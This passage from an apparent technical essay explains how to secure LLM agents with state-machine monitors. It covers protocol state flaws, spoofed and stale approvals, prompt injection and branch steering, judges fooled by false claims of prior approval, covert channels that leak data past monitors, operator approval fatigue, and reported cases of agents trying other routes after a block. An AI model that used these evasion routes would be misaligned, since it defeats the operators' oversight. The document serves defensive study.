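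They blame most of the flaws on programmers who combined state machines that were each correct. Suppose one option requires message A and then B, and another requires C and then D. To reuse code, a programmer may write a single machine that accepts A or C first, and B or D second. It handles both options but also accepts A followed by D, which belongs to neither option and which nobody has analysed.

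The TLS library in Java gave each message a number and checked little more than that the numbers kept rising, so the other side could leave messages out. A Java client accepted a handshake even without the message that turns on encryption. An attacker on the network could therefore pose as any website, and the client would treat the unencrypted connection as secure.

Beurdouche and colleagues generated their tests from correct handshakes by three rules:

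- **Skip:** leave out a required message.
- **Hop:** start one correct sequence and continue with a message from another.
- **Repeat:** send an earlier message again.

Each test stopped at the first forbidden message. A correct library responds to that message with an error, so any other response, or no response, was a reason to inspect the code.

The number of failed tests was a poor guide to the danger. The client in Mono, an open-source version of Microsoft's .NET software, failed 32 of 35 tests. The Java client failed 6 of 71 but would still accept an impostor server. After Oracle fixed the most serious Java flaw, the Java server still accepted 34 forbidden sequences, down from 46. Developers should therefore rerun the whole set of tests after a fix, not just the reported case.

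SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote computer, has had similar problems. Winter-Smith's *Technical Advisory* describes a 2018 flaw in libssh, a library with code for both clients and servers. Normally the client asks to log in, and the server checks the client's credentials and replies with a "success" message. But libssh chose which code to run for each incoming message by the message's type alone. If a client sent "success" to the server, the server ran the code meant for clients, which marked the session as logged in. According to libssh's release notice, an attacker could log in this way without any credentials.

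The server checked that a session was logged in before opening a channel for commands. The check itself worked, but it relied on a state that was wrong. The fix set stricter conditions on which messages may change that state, and when.

*Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) used a more thorough kind of test, called state learning. A program sends a server many sequences of messages and works out a state machine that would explain the replies. It then searches for sequences where the server and this machine behave differently, and corrects the machine until it finds no more. A person can compare the resulting machine with the specification without seeing the server's code.

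Researchers learned 33 state machines from ten SSH servers to check the rule that any unnecessary message during the handshake must end the connection. Seven servers broke it. Three blocked particular messages instead of allowing only permitted ones, so messages the programmers had overlooked got through. Two lifted the restriction before both sides had finished the handshake. The other two, including libssh, enforced the rule only for some kinds of handshake.

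The worst flaw was in the SSH server of Erlang/OTP, software common in telecommunications equipment. Bäumer (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-32433* that an attacker could run code on the server without logging in, and estimated the flaw's severity at 10.0, the top of the scale. In a follow-up message, Bäumer explained that other testing tools had missed the flaw because the server did not reply to the forbidden messages. State learning exposed it because one forbidden message changed how the server treated the next.

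A tester can examine the example machine in the same way, with a script in place of the models and the operator. The script tries each of the nine events in each of the six states from each of the four terminals, 216 attempts in all. The monitor should accept 13 of them. After each of the other 203, the tester should check that the state hasn't changed and that nothing ran in the sandbox, because an error message alone doesn't prove that the event had no effect.

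The Erlang flaw took two forbidden messages, so single events are not enough. A normal run of the example has seven events, from *task* to *finish*. One extra event can go in 8 places, and two can go in 36 combinations of places. With 36 pairs of event and sender to choose from, the number of test runs with up to two extra events is

1 + 36 × 8 + 36² × 36 = 46,945.

That is practical when no model has to run, but the script has to be separate software. Bäumer and colleagues found that SSH developers struggled to check their own patches because their programs couldn't send the forbidden sequences.

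Tests of this kind vary the order of messages much more than their contents, and passing them doesn't prove that a program is correct. Beurdouche and colleagues also wrote a replacement state machine for OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, and used a verification tool to prove that the new code follows the specification.

### Events from the wrong sender

The libssh server obeyed a message that only a server should send. The equivalent in the example would be a *yes* from the Planner. The monitor prevents this by identifying the sender from the terminal, but this protection is lost if a developer puts the approval question in a chat where the Planner can also write.

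*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that an approval is useful only if someone who controls the agent can't produce it. The paper cites two failures from a red-team study, *Agents of Chaos*. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, not the owner. In the other, an agent gave administrative access to someone who had changed their display name to the owner's.

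The fix is to send approvals over a channel that no model can write to and require the operator to log in to it. The operator can also sign each approval with a key on a phone. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, signing on a phone had no measurable benefit beyond that of a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. Phone signing would still help if the attacker controlled that computer.

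Designers can also forget events that bypass the normal authentication. At the end of a TLS handshake, each side checks a code computed from the handshake messages to detect tampering. That code doesn't cover the message that turns on encryption, so the check couldn't detect the error when older versions of OpenSSL accepted that message too early. An agent system may have similar exceptions, such as timeouts, restarts and administrator commands, and each needs its own check of the sender. Any message that chooses the next agent also needs this check, because Triedman and colleagues redirected work with text from a file.

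### A command that changes after approval

A program may check a condition and then act on the result after the condition has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In the example, the check is the operator's *yes* and the use is the Worker's command.

Suppose the six-state machine has no register. The Planner proposes adding the renewal date to the calendar file, and the operator approves. The machine moves to Run, which records that the operator approved something but not what. If the Worker then submits a command that deletes the file, the machine can't tell the difference:

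| Step | Six states alone | With a register |
|---|---|---|
| Planner proposes "add the date" | Approve | Approve, with "add the date" stored |
| Operator answers *yes* | Run | Run, with "add the date" stored |
| Worker submits "delete the file" | The file is deleted | The monitor refuses the command |

Adding states would help only if there were few possible commands. With a separate Approve and Run state for each command, ten commands would need 24 states. The number of possible free-text commands is unlimited, so the example machine needs its register. The monitor could also run the stored text itself, so that the Worker could not submit anything else.

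European payment rules follow the same principle. The code that approves an online payment must be specific to one amount and one payee, and changing either makes it invalid. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run agents and their tools. In eight, they could measure whether an action could be changed between approval and execution, and in four of those it could. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by saving the complete call when it requests approval and later running the saved copy.

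A command's effect can change after approval even if its text stays the same. For example, someone could edit the script after the operator approves "python update_calendar.py". Kodathala and colleagues cite a report of approvals in which a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, led somewhere other than the approval screen had shown. The register should therefore also hold each file's final location and a fingerprint of the script's contents, and the monitor should run a protected copy so that nobody can edit the script after the comparison. Agenra, a language by Shivakumar and colleagues, is stricter. An approval there covers particular stored values, so the agent needs a new approval even if it generates an identical summary again.

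The approval screen should show the command from the register, not the Planner's description of it. In one case that Kodathala and colleagues tested, an agent added a hidden recipient to an email and left this out of its description. All fifteen language models acting as approvers accepted the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw a card generated from the actual call. Across all the tests, the card raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the figures don't show how often a human operator would notice an attack.

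An approval can also go out of date even if the command stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves marking an invoice as paid, and someone then blocks the vendor. The paper's system, EffectMatch, stores the version of the data behind each approval and rejects the approval if that version has changed. The comparison and the action must happen as one indivisible step, or the data could change between them.

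Agents often act on information that could have changed since they read it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office, banking, travel and Slack tasks by hand. In 56 of them, the agent could read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it hadn't changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after an agent plans a click and before it clicks.

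Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences together, and the share of runs with such a gap fell only from 12% to 8%. One defence merged two tool calls into a single operation, which shortened the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Another, a finite state machine that watched for risky pairs of tools, caught at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences because it had only the tools' descriptions and no information about the task. The register in the example avoids this difficulty because the designer has already decided which value must stay the same.

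### Parallel calls and lost replies

Every guard relies on the monitor's own records, so two parallel calls can both pass a check before the monitor has recorded either one. Sikaroudi's library Concordat therefore turns off parallel tool calls. Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor holds a lock from the start of each call until it has processed the result. During that time, an administrator can't issue a new approval, and a slow tool delays all other work.

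The connection may break after the Worker sends a payment but before the bank replies. If the monitor then records a failure and allows another attempt, the vendor may be paid twice. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the request goes out, so it stays used even if the system crashes. A payment that did fail therefore needs a new approval.

Refunding a failed attempt can be reasonable when little is at stake. Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI, gives users a quota of free messages and refunds any that fail. A duplicate message costs almost nothing, unlike a duplicate payment.

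The example machine has no good transition for a lost reply. If *result* never arrives, the machine stays in Run. If a timeout returned it to Plan, the Planner could propose the same payment again. The designer could add a seventh state in which no model runs until the operator finds out what happened, but moving to Halt is simpler and also safe. The monitor should save each new state to disk before it lets a command run. Otherwise, restarting after a crash could restore an earlier state in which the approval is still unused.

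A reply of "success" can be misleading too. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a database updates an invoice as requested, but one of its rules also creates a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch holds the changes back, compares them with the approved ones and cancels everything if they differ. In a test with 12 business tasks and 39 combinations of task and fault, it rejected every faulty result and kept every correct one. This method works only where the system can undo a change. After an email has gone out, EffectMatch can only stop the steps that depend on it.

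A register can also go wrong through simple arithmetic. Sikaroudi reports that version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts when one agent handed part of its budget to another. An agent with 10 tool calls left could hand over −5 and have 10 − (−5) = 15. The state machine was correct, but agents could raise the limit it relied on. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and at least zero.

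### When someone changes the rules

A machine that was secure when deployed can become insecure when someone edits it. Shivakumar and colleagues designed Agenra partly to check such edits. Their main example is a task in which an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor has an ordered list of permissions and counts each deletion against the first permission that covers it and has uses left. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A.

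Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file:

| Sequence | Original permissions | First permission widened |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| Delete A, then B | Both succeed | The monitor refuses to delete B |
| Delete A, then A again | The monitor refuses the second deletion | Both succeed |

In the second row, deleting A now uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. In the third row, the two deletions of A use both permissions. The change only added a permission, but it broke a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one. A developer who tried each deletion separately, or ran the task once with B first, would not notice anything wrong.

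A better rule for choosing which permission to use up can't always prevent the loss. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of either A or B, and another allows a single deletion of either A or C. If the agent deletes A first, the monitor has to use up one of them. If it uses up the first, the agent can't delete B next, and if it uses up the second, the agent can't delete C. The monitor has to choose before it receives the next request, so either choice will make some legitimate task fail.

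Agenra checks a change before it takes effect. It tries to match the use of permissions under the old rules with their use under the new ones, so that every call the old rules allowed still has a permission available. If the match holds after every possible call, then any sequence of calls that the old rules allowed still works, whatever its length. Raising a quota or adding a permission to the end of the list always passes. For other changes, the proof checker Lean tests a proposed match.

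Shivakumar and colleagues tested this check on 51 changes. It approved all 21 that preserved every legitimate task and none of the 30 that broke one. They wrote the changes themselves, including all 24 possible orders of a list of four permissions, so the result doesn't show how often real edits break legitimate tasks. Approval covers only tasks that start after the change, so a developer should let running tasks finish, or stop them, before installing new rules.

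An approved change can still be unsafe, because the check only detects broken tasks. For example, adding a second permission to delete A breaks no task, but it lets the agent delete A twice. To find such problems, Agenra searches all event sequences up to a chosen length for forbidden results. For a small task with six tools, the search took about 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight, so it suits only short tasks.

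The example machine is small enough to search fully after every edit. Its designer should keep a list of runs that must work and a list of runs that must never happen, and check both each time.

### A review table

A reviewer can look for each sign in the design, code or logs, then run the test in a copy of the system where a mistake does no harm.

| Failed assumption | Visible sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
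| The program follows its table | An event has an effect in a state that should refuse it | Send every event from every terminal in every state, then add one or two extra events to normal runs |
| Each event comes from its proper sender | A model can write to the channel that carries approvals | Send *yes* from each model's terminal and check that the machine stays in Approve |
| The approved command is the one that runs | The approval record names a task or a tool but not the full command | After *yes*, change one argument, then the script that the command names |
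| The facts behind the approval still hold | The approval has no expiry time or data version | Approve a payment, block the vendor, then try to pay |
| The monitor handles one call at a time | The log shows more actions than approvals | Submit two commands at once after a single *yes* |
| The monitor knows what happened | The log contains a request without an outcome | Cut the connection after a payment, restart the monitor and count the payments |
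| Stored limits can only shrink | A budget grows after an agent hands over work | Hand over a negative amount |
| A rule change does only what its author meant | A familiar task fails, or a one-time action succeeds twice | Run the lists of required and forbidden sequences under the old and new rules |

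## What harm is possible when every transition is legal?

Suppose the supplier's contract renews on 1 March, but a hidden line makes the Reader answer 1 May. The monitor accepts the answer because it is a valid date and arrives in the Read state. The Planner proposes adding it to the calendar, the operator approves, and the Worker runs exactly the approved command. The company then misses its chance to cancel. The monitor worked correctly throughout, but its rules cover only the form and order of events, so it could not catch the false date.

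The operator can also cause harm with a legal event. If the operator answers *yes* to a command that deletes the only copy of a file, the machine moves from Approve to Run, just as it would for a harmless command.

Fixing the whole plan in advance doesn't solve this, because misleading content can still steer the agent into a valid but harmful branch of the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found this problem, called branch steering, in an agent that operates a computer and can be misled by what is on the screen (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*). Taking important values from a trusted source helps. In a test described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), the plan used the shipping address from the user's request when the request supplied one. The renewal date has no trusted source because it appears only in the contract.

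### What passed the strictest monitor

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026), Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar measured how much harm remains when a monitor enforces good rules. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 simulated tools, seven of which change something, for example by sending an email or adjusting industrial equipment. In the attacked runs, the agent read something that contained an injected instruction.

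They compared four monitors of increasing strictness. The loosest only checked each tool against a list of permitted tools. The next two also checked the arguments of each call, and the stricter of these guarded against disguised arguments. The strictest monitor gave the agent only the permissions its current task needed and stopped it from sending out confidential data. Independently of the monitor, a separate program compared what the agent had done with what the user's request authorised.

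The table shows how often the attacker's goal succeeded in 156 attacked runs per monitor and model:

| Monitor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-specific permissions | 1% (2 runs) | 8% (12 runs) |

With the strictest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs. All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings and the attacker injected text requesting a false statement. The agent had permission to write that report, and no check on the tool or the file name can show whether the report is true.

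The model determines how often an attack succeeds if the policy allows it. If the runs were divided evenly among the tasks, each task had 12 runs, and the larger model wrote the false report in all 12 while the smaller one wrote it in two. Even a more obedient model would have produced at most 12 successful attacks, because the monitor blocked the attacks in the other 12 tasks. That limit applies only to the attacks in the test. In a simulation where a fully compromised model tried a whole library of attacks, 23% of runs succeeded, some of them by putting a harmful link in a permitted email.

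The clean result on the other tasks is partly due to the test's design, because the strictest monitor's permissions matched the list that the judging program used. The models are also small and old, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defences. Aljumaily and colleagues rate the harm of a false report at 3 out of 10, because they score the tool used and ignore the report's content. In a real plant, a false pressure report could be much more harmful.

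They also added two defences that depend on a model's judgement, marking outside text as data and having the same model check it for injected instructions. Combined with the strictest monitor, these defences stopped every attack on both models. But with the smaller model, the agent completed only 44% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% under the monitor alone.

### Guards that depend on a judge

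Some useful rules depend on such judgements. A rule might forbid emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the list, but someone or something has to judge whether the text contains personal data. A simple test in code, such as Sikaroudi's keyword test for consent, can also get the meaning wrong.

In the July 2026 work on gates, Ray analyses judges that score the risk of each proposed action. The gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. It can err by letting a violation through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless action (a false block).

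Suppose a judge has scored 100 emails that leak personal data and 1,000 that don't:

| Score | Leaking emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 |
| Medium | 20 | 170 |
| Low | 10 | 800 |

If the gate blocks only high scores, it misses 30% of leaks and blocks 3% of harmless emails. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 10% of leaks and blocks 20% of harmless emails. It can catch every leak only by blocking every email. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, no other rule based on these scores can block fewer harmless emails at the same miss rate.

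The designer can improve the trade-off only by giving the judge more information or by making better use of that information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions, in which the user had requested one action and untrusted text had requested the other. Counting ties as half, a judge that saw only the actions would rate the unauthorised one as riskier in 50% of pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 56% of pairs, and one with 7 billion did so in 97%.

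Long tasks make the trade-off worse. If an agent attempts a leak at each of 20 steps and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A designer who wants to keep that chance below 10% without assuming independence can aim for a miss rate of 10% ÷ 20 = 0.5% per step. In the example, the gate would then also have to block 95% of the low-scoring emails, which would bring the total to 96% of all harmless emails.

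### The 23-judge test

Ray had 23 language models score 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from the AgentDojo benchmark. The chance that a randomly chosen attack goal scored higher than a randomly chosen user task ranged from 66% to 86%, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently better at telling the two apart.

Ray then calibrated each judge by choosing its threshold from examples with known answers. With n known violations and a target miss rate t, the threshold is the k-th lowest violation score, where k is (n + 1) × t rounded down. For example, 19 violations and a 10% target give k = 2, so the gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the second-lowest violation. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything.

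At a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything because the sample was so small. Half of the 35 attack goals were used for calibration, and 18 × 0.05 is less than one. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. At 20%, it missed about 14% of violations, but the margin of error reached 26%, so the data didn't establish that it met the target.

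The judges received each instruction without the surrounding conversation, so they might do better in a real system. Many are also small or old models. The test still shows that an almost useless gate can meet a safety target, so developers should report false blocks alongside misses.

Calibration also assumes that future violations will resemble the examples, but an attacker can word violations to look harmless. Ray added a short false claim of prior approval to each of the 35 attack goals and kept the threshold at the middle of the scale. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, including Gemma-2-9B, whose rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed slightly fewer violations than before.

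For a single step, the miss rate under attack is at most the target rate plus the largest increase the attacker can cause. A gate calibrated to a 10% miss rate could have a 50% miss rate if clever wording adds 40 points. If wording could add at most 4 points, the designer could calibrate the gate to 6% and still keep the miss rate under attack to at most 10%. But testing attacks gives only a lower limit on the largest increase, since another attacker may find more effective wording.

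### What happens after a refusal

A test without the gate can also mislead, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that have equally good judges and behave identically when nothing is blocked. After a refusal, the first stops safely, while the second may propose another violation. The second therefore needs more blocking to stay safe, but records of ungated runs don't show this.

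Ray observed the effect in real runs of a small agent on AgentDojo. With a strict gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the gate blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, while 5 succeeded only when it was on, so it helped overall. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, while 22 succeeded only when it was on, a difference that could be due to chance.

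Agents also try other approaches when they meet ordinary obstacles. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated monitor blocked the attempt. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit.

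In the example machine, the Planner can rephrase a rejected proposal until a fallible guard accepts it. The machine can count refusals in a register and move to Halt when there are too many. Claude Code's Auto Mode similarly goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Covert channels

A model can also leak information through permitted events without writing it in any message. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a service program from passing a customer's private data to the program's owner. The owner has to see the customer's bill, so the program could encode private data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

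Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel because its purpose is to carry information. A covert channel uses something that isn't meant to carry information. For example, one program can vary how heavily it uses a computer, and another can detect the resulting changes in speed. Even if the signal is weak and noisy, suitable encoding can get a message through reliably, though perhaps slowly.

A state machine leaves many such channels open, because it has to permit choices. In Plan, the Planner can send *query*, *propose* or *finish*, and each choice can convey up to log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits to anyone who observes it. Ten harmless appointments can be added to a calendar in 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone can carry almost 22 bits, enough for a six-digit code. If an observer can distinguish eight delays before a message, each delay can carry 3 bits. Refusals carry information too. When two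 agents share a budget, one can learn from a refusal that the other has spent the money.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, proposes sending requests only in fixed time windows, padding outputs to fixed sizes, using fixed templates and limiting the rate of messages. Such measures reduce what a model can convey, but each leaves something:

| Signal | Measure | What remains |
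|---|---|---|
| Delay | Send messages only at fixed times | Whether a message goes out at each time |
| Length | Make every message the same size | The choice of values inside it |
| Order | Sort messages before sending them | Which messages are in the batch |
| Refusal | Give the same reply whatever the reason | Whether the action took effect |

With one sending time per minute, a model can convey up to 60 bits an hour by choosing whether to send a message at each one. Allowing one sending time every ten minutes reduces this to 6 bits an hour but delays the work. The monitor could fill the empty times with dummy messages that an observer can't tell from real ones. Lampson suggests similar measures, such as slowing a program down or generating unnecessary disk activity, and warns that they may be very inefficient. According to a Purdue University lecture, Lipner's 1975 comment on Lampson's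 paper considers giving each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, and concludes that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its amount. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) does this with a ledger of how much information an agent's output could carry. The limit, like Trident's bit budgets, holds even for encodings nobody has recognised, but it covers only the channels the ledger counts.

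As with typed messages, limiting the number of bits sent may not limit the harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that nothing makes an ordinary program leak the most damaging fact first, whereas a capable model can select it. If sender and receiver both understand which fact matters, such as whether a patient has a certain diagnosis, the channel only needs to carry a yes or no.

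Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would let a limit on leakage support a limit on harm: the sender cannot choose strategically, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the channel's capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact. The last condition is easy to meet if the harm requires leaking a long document. It is very hard to meet if the harmful fact is whether a patient has a diagnosis that one patient in a hundred has, because the answer contains only about 0.08 bits on average.

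### The operator as a fallible guard

Human approval is another guard that depends on a judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous ones users approve.

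In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto Mode, which uses a model to judge commands, blocked 89% of the same commands. Human review would have added little to Auto Mode, since testers caught only 6 commands that it allowed.

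The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making Auto Mode the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave users too little information to judge it (some cases involved both).

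One reply is that people make better decisions when requests are rare and specific. The fall from 17% to 5% supports this. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests, although plans may need changes more often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of the 15 production systems with runtime approval ask about single commands or calls. A few ask for one decision on a whole plan, or ask only when an action would leave the sandbox.

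But reducing the number of requests may not be enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How requests reached the user | Average requests | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions stopped overall |
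|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model handled routine actions | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

In the last group, people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later. The 67% figure is somewhat inflated, because people who chose "never" for an action didn't see a request for it. But this group also stopped the fewest unrequested actions overall, though some of those actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan extended recruitment for this group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

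The remaining requests therefore have to show why they matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone and requiring extra confirmation when it can't. Approval cards like those of Kodathala and colleagues would also make requests more specific.

The designer of the example machine could let harmless, reversible commands run without approval and forbid commands that no task needs. The operator would then decide only on the remaining commands. Firm rules don't depend on the operator staying alert. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

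The machine should also limit how often a model can request approval. If an operator has a 90% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others, the chance of approving at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised agent with no monitor except a human reviewer eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Limiting the agent to one request per run reduced this to 17% of runs. The reviewer's error rates were assumptions, so the simulation results illustrate the effect but don't predict how real people would behave. Such a limit stops legitimate work that needs more approvals, and the operator must then decide whether to start a new task.
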